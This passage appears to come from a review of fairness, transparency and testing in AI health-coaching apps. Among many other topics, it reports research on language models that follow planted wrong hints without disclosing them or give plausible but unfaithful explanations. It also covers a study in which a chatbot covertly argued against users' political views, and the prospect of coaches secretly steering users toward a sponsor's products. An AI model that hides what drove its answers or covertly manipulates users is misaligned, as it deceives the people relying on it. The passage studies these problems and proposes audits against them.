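Errors can also distort a trial of the app itself. *Efficacy of FiberMore, an AI-Based mHealth Intervention to Increase Dietary Fiber Intake* describes a planned diabetes trial that will estimate fibre from meal photos. The researchers accept that the AI may misread regional and home-cooked dishes, but argue that this is unlikely to bias the comparison because both groups use the same method. That holds only if the two groups eat similar food. If the programme persuades people to cook lentil stews and the AI misjudges their fibre content, the error will be larger in the group using the programme.

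A developer can check a food tool by weighing and photographing dishes that its intended users eat, including home cooking. The results should show the average over- or underestimate for each cuisine, because a single accuracy figure can hide errors in opposite directions.

### Labels that stand in for need

Accurate measurements can still produce a biased tool if the software predicts the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The score predicted each patient's future health costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

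That assumption failed because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The software therefore gave Black patients lower scores. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

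The software did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would not have helped. Its cost predictions were fairly accurate for both groups, so a developer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Behaviour change tools use similar labels. A company might use app openings to decide who is "motivated" enough for a call from a human coach, but a carer with two jobs may rarely open the app and still badly want the call. The method that Obermeyer and colleagues used can also test these labels. It compares groups of people with the same score on something closer to the real need, such as their blood sugar or whether they say they want help. If one group consistently has greater need at the same score, the label is biased against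 it.

### One rule learned from everyone

Oralytics learns one rule from all its users, which can harm a minority of them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing for 80% of people and takes away 10 seconds for the other 20%, perhaps because it irritates them. The average gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 seconds, so the tool looks successful and the shared rule prompts everyone, including the 20% who brush for less time as a result. Prompting only the people who benefit would raise the average gain to 8 seconds.

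A shared rule can make different decisions for people with different habits, as the Oralytics rule can because its state includes recent brushing and app use. The harm arises when nothing in the state identifies the people who are worse off under the rule. If most of them brush before the prompt arrives, for instance, adding usual brushing time to the state would let the rule avoid prompting them.

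Trella and colleagues expected their participants to differ and still chose pooling, because one person supplies so little data. To see why this matters, suppose that a person's brushing time varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 50 seconds. If prompts go out on half of the 140 occasions, the standard error of that person's estimated gain at the end of the trial is:

50 × √(1/70 + 1/70) ≈ 8.5 seconds

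This is almost as large as the 10-second effect the software is meant to detect. Separate rules would therefore lead to the wrong choice for about 12% of people after ten weeks, and for 30% after two weeks. With so much noise, a rule based only on someone's own data can work worse for them than a rule based on everybody's.

Partial pooling is a compromise that starts with the group's average and relies more on the person's own data as they accumulate:

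estimated gain = w × (own gain) + (1 − w) × (average gain)

w = (variance between people) ÷ (variance between people + squared standard error)

In the example, the variance between people is 64, so w is 0.15 after two weeks and 0.47 after ten. If someone's own data show a loss of 10 seconds, their estimated gain after two weeks is still 3.6 seconds, so the prompts continue. After ten weeks the estimate is −1.6 seconds, so the prompts stop. The table shows how often each method would lead to the wrong choice.

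| Method | Wrong after two weeks | Wrong after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared rule | 20% | 20% |
| Separate rules | 30% | 12% |
| Partial pooling | 19% | 9% |

Partial pooling performs best here, but the calculation assumes that the developer already knows how much people differ. Partial pooling also gives little early protection, since most people harmed by prompts would still receive them after two weeks. MiWaves, the cannabis app, used a form of partial pooling.

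The Oralytics team compared only two options, full pooling and separate rules. Simulations before the trial favoured pooling. After the trial, Trella and colleagues built a simulation from the 72 participants whose data had survived a storage error, and ran it 500 times with each method. Average brushing was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. The lowest quarter of brushers fell below 43.0 seconds with both methods.

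Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile. But the difference is only a third of a second, so the result is better evidence that pooling did no harm on average than that it helped. It also doesn't show whether prompts harmed a minority, because the people who brush least are not necessarily the ones whom prompts discourage. To find out, a developer would estimate the effect of prompts for each group, with its uncertainty, and look for groups in which the effect may be negative.

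### People who stop supplying data

Learning from everyone becomes riskier when people leave at different rates. Suppose prompts add 10 seconds of brushing for 45 people in a ten-week trial and take away 10 seconds for 55. The average effect is −1 second, so the software should stop prompting. But the 55 find the prompts annoying, and they stop using the toothbrush and app after two weeks. They supply only a fifth as much data as the others and count as 11 people instead of 55:

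(45 × 10 − 11 × 10) ÷ 56 ≈ 6 seconds

The prompts now appear clearly beneficial in the data, so the software sends them to every newcomer. More of the people they annoy then leave, and the data from those who stay make the prompts look even more beneficial.

Zhao warns that missing responses can signal disengagement and that developers should not treat them as neutral. Filling the gaps with average values could increase bias, because it would give people who left in frustration the results of people who stayed. Excluding missing data can also add bias. When Oralytics could not obtain valid data for a decision, it left that decision out of the weekly update. This protects the software from corrupted records, but a group with worse internet connections will have less influence on the shared rule.

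A similar loop can start when a tool gives some people less help. Zhao describes how giving a group fewer resources can reduce the benefit observed in that group, which then seems to justify giving it even less. The minimum prompt probability in Oralytics offers some protection, because the software keeps prompting people it would otherwise almost stop prompting, although it cannot collect evidence from anyone who has deleted the app.

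Developers can look for both loops by plotting how many people in each group still supply data each week and how many prompts they receive. They can also send a short exit question by text or post, instead of through the app, to learn whether people left because they were annoyed or no longer needed help.

### Advice that changes with the user

A language model can treat users differently even if it has no sensor and learns nothing from them, because it responds to what they reveal about themselves. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the patient's personal details, such as race, income, housing or sexuality. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income. They more often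 directed some groups, including Black patients who were homeless, to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

The cases came from emergency medicine, so the results do not show how often an AI coach would change its advice on diet or exercise. But a developer can easily use the same method to test a coach by writing a message such as "I get out of breath on the stairs and want to start running" and adding different details about the user. Each version should be run many times, because a model's answers vary even when the message stays the same.

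A clinician then has to judge the differences, since some are appropriate. The Sweetch trial counted Asian participants as overweight from a body mass index of 23 and everyone else from 25, so identical weight advice could be wrong for one group. It also helps to suggest free exercise to someone short of money, as long as that person is still told to have their breathlessness checked. A useful test therefore lists in advance what every user should receive, such as the same safety warnings and referrals, and allows the rest to vary.

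Coaches also need to ask about circumstances that no device records. The lifestyle coaches who reviewed the Coachable Health Age plans noted that wearable data leave out work schedules, caring duties and access to places to exercise. A model without this information may plan the same morning run for everyone, though it suits an office worker better than a nurse coming off a night shift.

### Equal prompts, equal benefit or equal outcomes

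Once developers find a difference between groups, they have to decide what would count as fair. Zhao argues that no single measure can settle this, because equal treatment, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health lead to different policies. In an invented example of this conflict, a toothbrushing app has 12 prompts a week to divide between a retired person and a student. The retired person brushes for 1,400 seconds a week without prompts, and each prompt adds 5 seconds. The student brushes for 1,310 seconds without prompts, and each prompt adds 10.

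| Aim | Prompts (retired person, student) | Seconds gained | Weekly brushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prompts | 6 and 6 | 30 and 60 | 1,430 and 1,370 |
| Equal benefit | 8 and 4 | 40 and 40 | 1,440 and 1,350 |
| Equal outcomes | 2 and 10 | 10 and 100 | 1,410 and 1,410 |

Aiming for equal benefit here gives fewer prompts to the student, who brushes less and responds better, and produces the smallest total gain. Aiming for equal outcomes produces the largest total gain, but only because the student responds well. If the student gained 2 seconds from each prompt, even all 12 prompts would leave them far behind.

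The conflict is sharpest when help is scarce. Messages cost almost nothing to send, so an app can usually send the student more without sending the retired person fewer, and the main limit is how many each will tolerate. But a human coach has limited hours, so spending more time with one user leaves less for others.

Most automated tools should at least leave no group worse off than it would be without the tool. Beyond that, the choice of measure depends on the tool's purpose. A public programme meant to narrow health gaps should look mainly at outcomes, while a company selling a general fitness app could reasonably aim for a worthwhile benefit in every group. Zhao recommends reporting several measures and stating which one guided the design.

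### Matching the remedy to the cause

Recruiting more widely is the best remedy when the data leave people out, but it takes deliberate effort. Early volunteers for the Kostrna heart-rate study mostly had a body mass index below 30, so the researchers capped that group at 33 people and then enrolled only heavier participants. They were less successful with skin tone, enrolling only four people in their darkest group. Developers who set targets before recruitment can spot such a gap in time to fill it.

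Separate models for subgroups help when the groups respond differently and each has plenty of data. They work badly for small groups, because each model would have data from only a handful of people. They can also miss important differences within a group. A model for women over 60, for example, still learns one rule for all of them, including those who find prompts annoying. Partial pooling is usually a better choice when people differ in ways nobody has recorded, because it can adapt to a person without first assigning them to a group.

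Constraints are useful when a developer can specify what must not happen. A rule could stop the software from prompting any group in which prompts appear to reduce brushing. But the software needs a reliable estimate for each group, which takes enough participants to detect the harm. If prompts appear to add 2 seconds of brushing in a small group, with a plausible range from a loss of 6 to a gain of 10, the rule would allow prompts that may well be harmful. Zhao similarly argues that apparent equality is weak evidence when the estimates are noisy.

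None of these methods can repair a bad measurement. If the tracker kept missing half of slow walkers' steps, recruiting 1,000 more slow walkers would only reinforce the software's estimate that messages do little for them. The developer would have to change the device or the reward before collecting more data.

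## Making the tool's decisions open to inspection

Most checks for bias depend on records of what a tool measured, decided and learned. A company may withhold those records or may never have saved them. Outsiders may lack information about four separate matters, and disclosing one does not reveal the others. For example, a company could publish its whole reward formula and still be unable to explain why one user got a message at two in the morning.

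| What may be hidden | Who needs to know | What they need it for |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool optimises | Auditors and regulators in full, users in plain words | Judging whether the reward could rise without better health |
| Why it acted in one case | The user concerned and any clinician advising them | Deciding whether to follow the advice |
| How it has changed | Auditors, regulators and clinicians who rely on an earlier trial | Checking that the evidence still describes the product |
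| That it is trying to influence the user | Users first, and regulators on their behalf | Agreeing, refusing or leaving |

### Models simple enough to read

A developer can usually disclose a tool's objective in a few lines. The Oralytics team published its full reward function, so anyone can see that a third minute of brushing still earns credit. Lalani and colleagues say only that the Sweetch algorithm assigns "rewards or penalties based on user behavior". That could describe software rewarded for exercise, for weigh-ins or for taps on a notification, and each of these objectives could produce a very different app.

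Explaining a single decision takes more than the objective, but with a model as simple as Oralytics a person can do it by hand. The software rescales its inputs, so that a week of brushing for about 28 seconds a session becomes −0.7 and prompts on 20% of occasions become −0.6. Suppose, with invented weights, that someone with those figures has not opened the app and it is now evening:

gain = 2 + 3 × 1 − 6 × (−0.7) − 4 × (−0.6) − 1 × 0 = 11.6 seconds

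The poor week of brushing accounts for 4.2 of those seconds and the evening for 3. In the morning, the estimate would have been 8.6 seconds. This breakdown is useful largely because a dentist could inspect it and disagree.

The weights show why the software acted, but they can be misread or wrong. Because the reward includes the penalty for frequent prompts, a negative weight on recent prompts may reflect that penalty more than any annoyance among users. The trial's estimates also came to favour morning prompts for people who had brushed poorly, received frequent prompts and not opened the app, but this was the pattern that Trella and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

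Chance is also part of why a user gets a particular message. If tonight's prompt had a 70% probability, the user received it partly because of a random draw. Oralytics also picks the wording at random. It chooses one of three categories of message with equal probability and then draws a message from that category, so there is no personal reason why one user got the chance of a gift for charity and another got feedback on their brushing.

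Coachable Health Age also allows this kind of reading. The 45-year-old in the earlier example can see how many years each input adds or takes off. A black-box age predictor, such as a neural network that estimates age from wearable data, gives only a total. Developers can add an explanation afterwards with common methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around a single case, or SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can show which inputs influenced an estimate but not how it would change if the person behaved differently.

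Readability did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. Age predictors based on wearable data correlated at only 0.14 with the modified heart-health score, against 0.51 for Coachable Health Age. However, developers train those predictors to guess a person's age rather than measure health, so the result does not show that an itemised formula would beat a neural network trained to predict disease.

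A readable formula can also use predictions from a model that people can't interpret. The coaching plans depend on SensorWM, a neural network whose 128 internal numbers have no plain meaning. Someone who asks why their plan recommends more walking can learn that a lower forecast heart rate improved the score, but not why the network predicts that their heart rate will fall.

### Explanations that sound right

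A language-model coach can give a fluent reason for any advice. The reason is *faithful* if it describes what actually led to the advice. Suppose a coach recommends a rest day because the user said they didn't feel like running, but cites the user's short night instead. That explanation is plausible, and a doctor might even agree with it, but it isn't faithful.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested this with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 100 medical exam questions and asked it to answer each one with up to five reasons, each quoting words from the question. Then they blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Removing the passage changed the answer for only about 10% of the reasons.

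They also added a hint to each question, naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time, but followed it about as often as the others did. People who use a health coach often supply similar hints, such as writing that the pain is probably just a pulled muscle.

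The researchers did not find a problem in every test. When they placed the correct answer at option B in all the worked examples, the models did not become more likely to choose B.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar deletion test on six models, most of them open. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer only 23.3% of the time. Correct answers changed less often (21%) than wrong ones (40%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A more mundane explanation is that models' answers to hard questions vary from one run to the next, so they will often change after a deletion regardless of what was deleted.

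Deletion tests can also make explanations look worse than they are. If a swollen knee and pain on the stairs are each enough to justify a rest day, removing either one leaves the advice unchanged, even though both contributed to it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the stated reasons matter.

A model's explanation can leave out things that affected its answer. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on model reasoning, describes models that corrected a mistake internally but left it in their written steps. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changed individual facts in a medical question and measured the effect on a Claude model's answers. The patient's mental state on arrival had by far the largest effect, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. This result comes from one question, so it shows that such omissions happen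 but not how often.

An explanation that omits something may still be true in the rest of what it says. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may leave out an influential cue because it had limited space to write its reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. An AI coach may need to write out its reasoning to build a 12-week training plan, but probably not to suggest an early night. Training a model on user approval can further distort its written reasoning.

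Users cannot easily judge the quality of a model's replies by reading them. Afolabi and colleagues had ten laypeople and five doctors rate three models' replies to 30 real patient questions. The doctors saw clear differences in quality between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well.

Developers can learn more about why the coach gave its advice by changing the facts it receives, as in the test for biased advice, than by asking it. If its stated reason for recommending rest is that the user slept five hours, they can change five to eight and run both versions repeatedly. If it recommends rest just as often after eight hours, the short night did not cause the recommendation.

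### If the tool works, does the reason matter?

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) notes that an answer can be complete and correct even when the stated reasoning did not cause it. Some people would accept this. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding how it works, because trials show that it is effective. On this view, a developer should spend money on a good trial instead of on explanations, which may be false.

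Sweetch is a good example for that side, because its reward is obscure, yet it did about as well as human coaches in a randomised trial. Research staff measured weight and blood sugar, and participants wore separate wrist monitors to record activity, so the result did not depend on the company's own data.

This argument is strong when applied to everyday nudges. If a walking prompt arrives for a poor reason, the user loses a few seconds, and a trial can measure whether such prompts help overall. The argument is much weaker where one piece of advice could injure someone. A trial measures the average effect across its participants, but a clinician needs to know whether the coach took account of a particular patient's heart condition. In such cases, a readable rule or a hard limit that staff can check is more useful than a persuasive written explanation.

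Trial results also cannot replace knowledge of the software's objective. A trial that measured only steps would not show that the software had increased them by reducing users' sleep, but someone who knew what the software was rewarded for would at least know to check for such effects. And the results apply only to the product tested, which may not be the one on sale.

### Changes during the Sweetch trial

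The Sweetch trial ran from October 2021 to December 2024, and its rules allowed the manufacturer to update the app during the trial. Lalani and colleagues report that the company added a library of educational content and a nutrition tracker that recognises meals from photos. The tracker replaced a feature in which users rated their own meals. Someone who finished in 2022 may therefore have used a different app from someone who finished in 2024. The researchers had already settled the questions for their survey on which features helped, so it did not cover the two additions.

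The research team published the timing and content of the updates. However, the company's platform collected the usage data, and the researchers received it only after the trial had ended, so they could not have noticed at the time if people stopped opening the app after an update. They also had not defined engagement in advance, so the link between heavy use and better results depends on a definition they chose later.

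The company had reasonable grounds to update the app. An app left unchanged for three years might have stopped working on new phones, and the trial would then have tested something nobody could buy. The result is best read as evidence about a service that the company kept revising. A clinic considering Sweetch now should ask what has changed since December 2024, especially in the reward or the notification rules.

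Academic trials of learning tools are usually stricter. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, explain that researchers specify the algorithm beforehand and normally don't change its logic once the trial starts. The software still updates its weights, but by a rule fixed in advance. But partway through its pilot, the MiWaves team found a bug that made the software get the time of day wrong. The team fixed it, gave the corrected program a new version number and recorded the switch, so analysts can tell which decisions came from the faulty code.

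### Recording a decision so that someone can rebuild it

A complaint or an injury may come to light months after the decision that led to it. By then the tool's weights will have changed and the engineers may have left, so an investigator can reconstruct the decision only from what the tool stored at the time. The following list combines what the Oralytics team saved with what Ghosh and colleagues recommend.

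| Record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| State, exactly as the software had it | Later corrections would hide what the software knew |
| Action, and whether a backup rule chose it | The learned policy may have played no part |
| Probability of that action | It helps to separate bad luck from a fault |
| Random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws | It lets the investigator repeat the same draw |
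| Reward, with the raw sensor data behind it | Someone can recalculate it under another definition |
| Code version and the weights in force | The same state can lead to another decision a week later |

One missing entry in a tool's records can make its decisions impossible to reconstruct. This happened in a trial of HeartSteps, an app that decides five times a day whether to suggest some physical activity. Step counts sometimes arrived too late, so the software used estimates to make its decisions. Nobody saved the estimates, and the real counts later filled the blanks. Ghosh and colleagues report that analysts could not work out afterwards how the software had made those decisions, because the final data, though more accurate, did not include the estimates it had used.

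Investigators need the logged probability of each prompt, as well as the prompts, to judge whether an unusual run is likely to be chance or a fault. Suppose a user complains of prompts on nine evenings in a row, and the logged probability was 0.69 each time. The chance of nine in a row is 0.69⁹, or about 3.5%, so in a trial of 72 people two or three would get such a run over any given nine evenings. If the logged probability was 0.2 each time, the chance would be about one in two million, and the investigator should look for a fault.

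Teams should also check that the log works before they need it. The Oralytics and MiWaves developers recalculated the model's weights from the stored data after each update and compared them with the weights in use. The log for a language-model coach also needs to include the exact model version, its standing instructions and the personal data in its input. A company can alter a model's behaviour without retraining it, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's instructions overnight.

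Inspection will still leave some gaps. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a wearable's maker may change how the device counts steps without telling anyone, and an app's own log would then show only that the user seemed to walk more.

A complete log is also a privacy risk. Sweetch's notifications draw on location and calendar entries, so a full record would show where people were and what they had planned. Ghosh and colleagues suggest saving the processed inputs and the code that produced them when there isn't enough storage for the raw data. This can also protect privacy, because an investigator may only need to know that someone was "at work", which reveals less than their coordinates.

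### Influence that users cannot see

Someone who installs a walking app expects it to push them to walk, but may not expect it to test messages on them, favour a sponsor's protein bars or wait until they are too tired to say no. Agreeing to the app's aim does not mean agreeing to every method, let alone to a second aim that the company has not disclosed.

Persuading people means giving them reasons they can weigh and reject, while manipulating them means bypassing their judgement, for instance through guilt, false urgency or a concealed motive. Alberts (2025), in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies*, criticises notifications that call inactive users lazy or show a cartoon character taking offence. These messages are not hidden, so openness alone does not make influence fair. Alberts argues that users should be able to understand the reasons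 for a suggestion, reflect on their own goals and choose how and when to act.

Applying that standard too literally would make some useful tools worse. A person giving up smoking may want an app to learn when they are tempted and interrupt them, without explaining itself each time. They have agreed to the method in advance and can switch it off, so their autonomy is intact. A practical test is whether users would object if they found out how the app had chosen the message. The smoker probably wouldn't, but the buyer of the protein bars might well feel cheated.

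A large recent experiment in politics tested how much hidden influence can achieve. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 American voters who had already used a chatbot for four weeks. For one group, the chatbot spent the next eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them finished with one conversation that argued openly against their view. The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

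Much of the difference arose because the covert chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. It raised the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Rarity does not explain the whole difference, since the estimated effect on people who did receive the covert argument was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. But the covert passages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation against 212 in the open one, and the survey measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, when it was probably strongest. The experiment therefore does not show that secrecy itself weakens an argument.

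Users noticed the covert persuasion only slightly. On a five-point scale, those with the covert chatbot rated it about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them than other participants rated theirs, and they were slightly less keen to keep using it. They trusted it about as much as others trusted theirs and sent about as many messages. They knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, so ordinary users might notice less.

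These results may not carry over to health habits, mainly because a health coach doesn't have to wait for a relevant topic to come up. Its users come to talk about food, sleep and exercise, so a slanted suggestion about supper looks like the service they asked for. The political chatbot argued against what people already believed, while a coach can present a sponsor's product as a step towards the user's own goal. It may also know when the user has slept badly. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot's instructions mild and did not train it to persuade, whereas a determined company could train its coach to do so.

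Other differences suggest the opposite. The experiment measured opinions, and people can change a survey answer far more easily than what they eat every evening. Someone may accept all of a coach's argument and still not go for a walk. Only a trial that measured behaviour could show which differences matter more.

A company that secretly steers people wrongs them by acting without their consent, even if the steering has little or no effect and whatever the law says about disclosure or manipulation. But the size of the effect helps auditors decide where to look first, and a coach that people consult daily about their bodies deserves more attention than a general chatbot that occasionally mentions a policy.

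Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and watching for changes in its replies. An auditor might ask a health-coaching chatbot every month what to eat after a run and count how often a brand appears. This would catch a slant that applies to everyone but could miss one aimed only at users whose records suggest they are lonely, anxious or easily led. Auditors therefore also need test accounts with different histories and access to the chatbot's standing instructions.

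## Testing the tool before release

Developers can replay the log that investigators use to reconstruct individual decisions, and estimate what a different policy would have achieved. This is the cheapest test before release, followed in order of cost by simulation, micro-randomised trials and conventional trials. Only the more expensive tests can show whether anyone's health improves, and they rarely show why.

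Zhao arranges the evidence for such tools as a ladder with six rungs. Each rung depends on the ones below it, so a large trial doesn't make up for a badly chosen reward. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Rung | Question | A failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the state, actions and reward make clinical sense? | The tool earns points for app openings when the aim is less salt |
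| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Hardly any records come from night-shift workers |
| Estimation | Would the new policy have scored higher? | It does no better than a fixed evening reminder |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | The gain vanishes if people tire of prompts sooner |
| Prospective study | Does the tool help people in real use? | Recorded steps rise but blood sugar doesn't change |
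| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after release? | A new sensor makes the learned rules wrong |

Zhao finds that most research on reinforcement learning in healthcare develops policies from old records and goes no further. Studies of health apps are more often randomised, but they tend to measure immediate behavioural responses rather than long-term health. Zhao wants every study to state the most advanced stage of testing it has reached. Buyers should ask vendors for the same information, since "tested" could mean anything from a simulation to a year-long trial.

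### Replaying past data

Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under an old policy to estimate how a new one would have scored. For example, an old tool might have suggested a walk at random on 60% of occasions, and the developer wants to test a policy that always suggests one at lunchtime and never in the evening. The developer keeps only the occasions on which the old tool did what the new policy would have done. That leaves 60% of lunchtimes but only 40% of evenings, so each remaining lunchtime counts 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67 times and each remaining evening 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times. The weighted average of the step counts that followed is the new policy's estimated score.

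The method works poorly when the effects of many decisions build up, because the developer then needs whole sequences of decisions that match. With five decisions a day, the old tool would have made a suggestion all ten times over two days in only 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% of cases, so an estimate for "always suggest" would rest on about six two-day records in every thousand. Developers can instead build a model that predicts how people respond to each action. Its estimates vary less, but they include the model's mistakes. Other methods combine the two approaches. Zhao recommends reporting at least two kinds of estimate, and warns that they can agree because they share a wrong assumption.

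*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a replay of the first trial of HeartSteps, a walking app, which enrolled 44 inactive adults for 42 days. The analysts compared three policies: never sending a suggestion, sending one whenever the person was available, and sending one only when they were available at home or work. They estimated that the home-or-work policy would add about 55 steps, or 22%, to the half hour after each decision, compared with sending nothing. That gain is about 0.2 on the logarithmic scale they used as the reward, and the 95% confidence interval for the policy's own score extended 0.26 either side. An interval for the gain could be narrower, because the same people supplied both estimates, but 22% is still a rough figure.

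Even a precise estimate would not be evidence of benefit. It measures only the reward, so a replay scored on steps cannot detect a loss of sleep. The reasons for past decisions can also bias it. If nurses used to phone the patients who sounded unwell, those patients may have done worse than the rest, which would make phone calls look harmful even if they helped. Randomising decisions, as in HeartSteps, removes this bias, but a new policy can still change the people it acts on. If it sends three times as many prompts, users may tire of them in a way that nobody in the old data did.

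Choosing the best of many policies also inflates its score. Suppose a developer replays 20 policies, none of which has any effect, and each independent estimate has a standard error of 10 steps. On average, the best of them will appear to add about 19 steps. Testing the winner on records not used to choose it would usually expose the mistake.

Replays can reveal bias if the developer checks who is missing from the data. The HeartSteps analysis kept 37 of the 44 participants, excluding three with technical problems and four who dropped out early. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* started with 37 and removed everyone who had never interacted with the app, which left 27. Each exclusion may suit the statistical question, but a policy tuned on those 27 people would use no data from users who ignored the app.

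Replaying old records will reveal proxy gaming only if the old tool already did it and the records include some outcome besides the reward. Old records could not have exposed the problem with the "same as yesterday" button in the earlier food-diary example. As for opacity, a replay needs the probability of each past action, so a company that cannot supply those probabilities has found a gap in its log. Even a successful replay doesn't explain why the new policy acts as it does.

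### Simulated users

Simulation lets a developer try actions that no real user has yet received. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, describe how to build a "digital twin" of the group that an app will serve. The twin is a set of computer models that produce plausible behaviour for many different users rather than copying one person. The team maps what affects what, gathers past data, fills the gaps and creates the virtual users. It then runs each candidate algorithm through many simulated trials and deploys the one that does best. Data from that deployment improve the twin for the next round.

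The hardest part is filling gaps in the past data. Between the first and second versions of HeartSteps, the study moved from Michigan to Seattle, and its participants changed from sedentary adults to people with high blood pressure. The original wristband was no longer available, so the team switched to a Fitbit. They also wanted the software to use app engagement, which the first trial had not recorded. When past data don't cover a new kind of message, experts have to guess how strongly people will respond.

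Those guesses can decide the result, as with the Oralytics penalty described earlier. The HeartSteps team now faces a similar difficulty. It plans to have its algorithm try to improve people's feelings about physical activity instead of their step counts, because recent research links those feelings more closely to staying active. Earlier trials didn't measure them, so the team infers them from how much people walked with and without prompts. A simulation built this way can help to choose between algorithms, but it cannot show that feelings are a better target than steps, because it already assumes a link between the two.

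Gazi and colleagues' main safeguard is to build some versions of the simulator on assumptions that differ from the designers' own. For HeartSteps, some versions use a different causal map from the one behind the algorithm, and others vary the strength of the prompts across the plausible range. An algorithm that outperforms the alternatives only when the designers' assumptions are correct is a poor choice. They also advise against deleting disengaged users from the data, and suggest checking results for the worst-off quarter of virtual users as well as the average.

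Using the same data twice can also make an algorithm look better than it is. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) draws on ADAPT, a trial of HeartSteps in cardiac rehabilitation patients, both to build a simulator and to set the next algorithm's starting values. Gazi and colleagues recommend splitting the data in such cases, because otherwise the algorithm starts with information about its simulated users that it will not have about real ones.

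More data can make simulations more realistic. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) uses a generative neural network pre-trained on step counts from the All of Us research programme, which should make the daily pattern of simulated walking more realistic. But ordinary Fitbit records contain no HeartSteps suggestions, so evidence about how people respond to them must still come from the much smaller HeartSteps trials.

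A developer with no user data might ask a language model to simulate users. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025) tested this against data from three studies of quitting smoking and one of mental well-being. They gave five open models descriptions of people, such as a smoker who thinks quitting is important but lacks confidence, and who has just received feedback from a human coach. The models predicted how much effort the person would put into the next activity and how their state would change. The researchers trained policies on these predictions and tested them on simulated users built from the real data.

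Policies based on the models' predictions about users beat the weakest comparisons, such as choosing activities at random, but only one pairing of model and study came close to the policy learned from real people. In the well-being study, four of the five models did no better than a policy that ignored such predictions. Human volunteers who made the same predictions did about as well as the best models, which suggests that the difficulty lies in predicting what people will do.

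Between 40 and 200 real records per action gave a more accurate picture than any model or the volunteers did. Newer language models may narrow the gap, but that many records are often easy to collect. If an app decides twice a day whether to send a prompt, ten people will produce about 70 records per option in a week. Ten people are too few to show how users differ, but their data would still be a better starting point than imagined answers.

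**Changing the reward.** A simulator suits the earlier test of changing the reward because it can produce steps, sleep and app use for every virtual user, whichever outcome the algorithm is rewarded for. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists steps, feelings about activity and engagement with the app as possible rewards for HeartSteps. A team could train a separate algorithm on each reward and compare them on all the outcomes.

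In an invented example, an app can send one message each evening. A walking prompt adds 600 steps but costs 10 minutes of sleep, and a bedtime prompt adds 15 minutes of sleep. The designers count each minute of sleep as worth a certain number of steps:

| Value of a minute of sleep | Walking prompt scores | Bedtime prompt scores | The app sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 600 − 200 = 400 | 300 | Walking prompt |
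| 30 steps | 600 − 300 = 300 | 450 | Bedtime prompt |

The choice changes when a minute of sleep is worth 24 steps. If nobody can explain why a minute should be worth 20 steps rather than 30, the designers should ask clinicians and users. Zhao suggests stating the range over which a policy remains acceptable. Here, the designers would state that the walking prompt is right only if a minute of sleep is worth fewer than 24 steps.

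Simulation is good at exposing proxy gaming that follows from the reward itself, but poor at predicting the new ways people will find to game the tool. A virtual user cannot shake a phone to earn steps unless somebody has programmed that behaviour. Simulation can show that an algorithm would neglect slow walkers if their tracker missed half their steps, but not how many steps the tracker actually misses. The developer can also rerun a decision with one input changed, which makes the algorithm less opaque to its own team, but helps outsiders only if the team publishes the code or the results.

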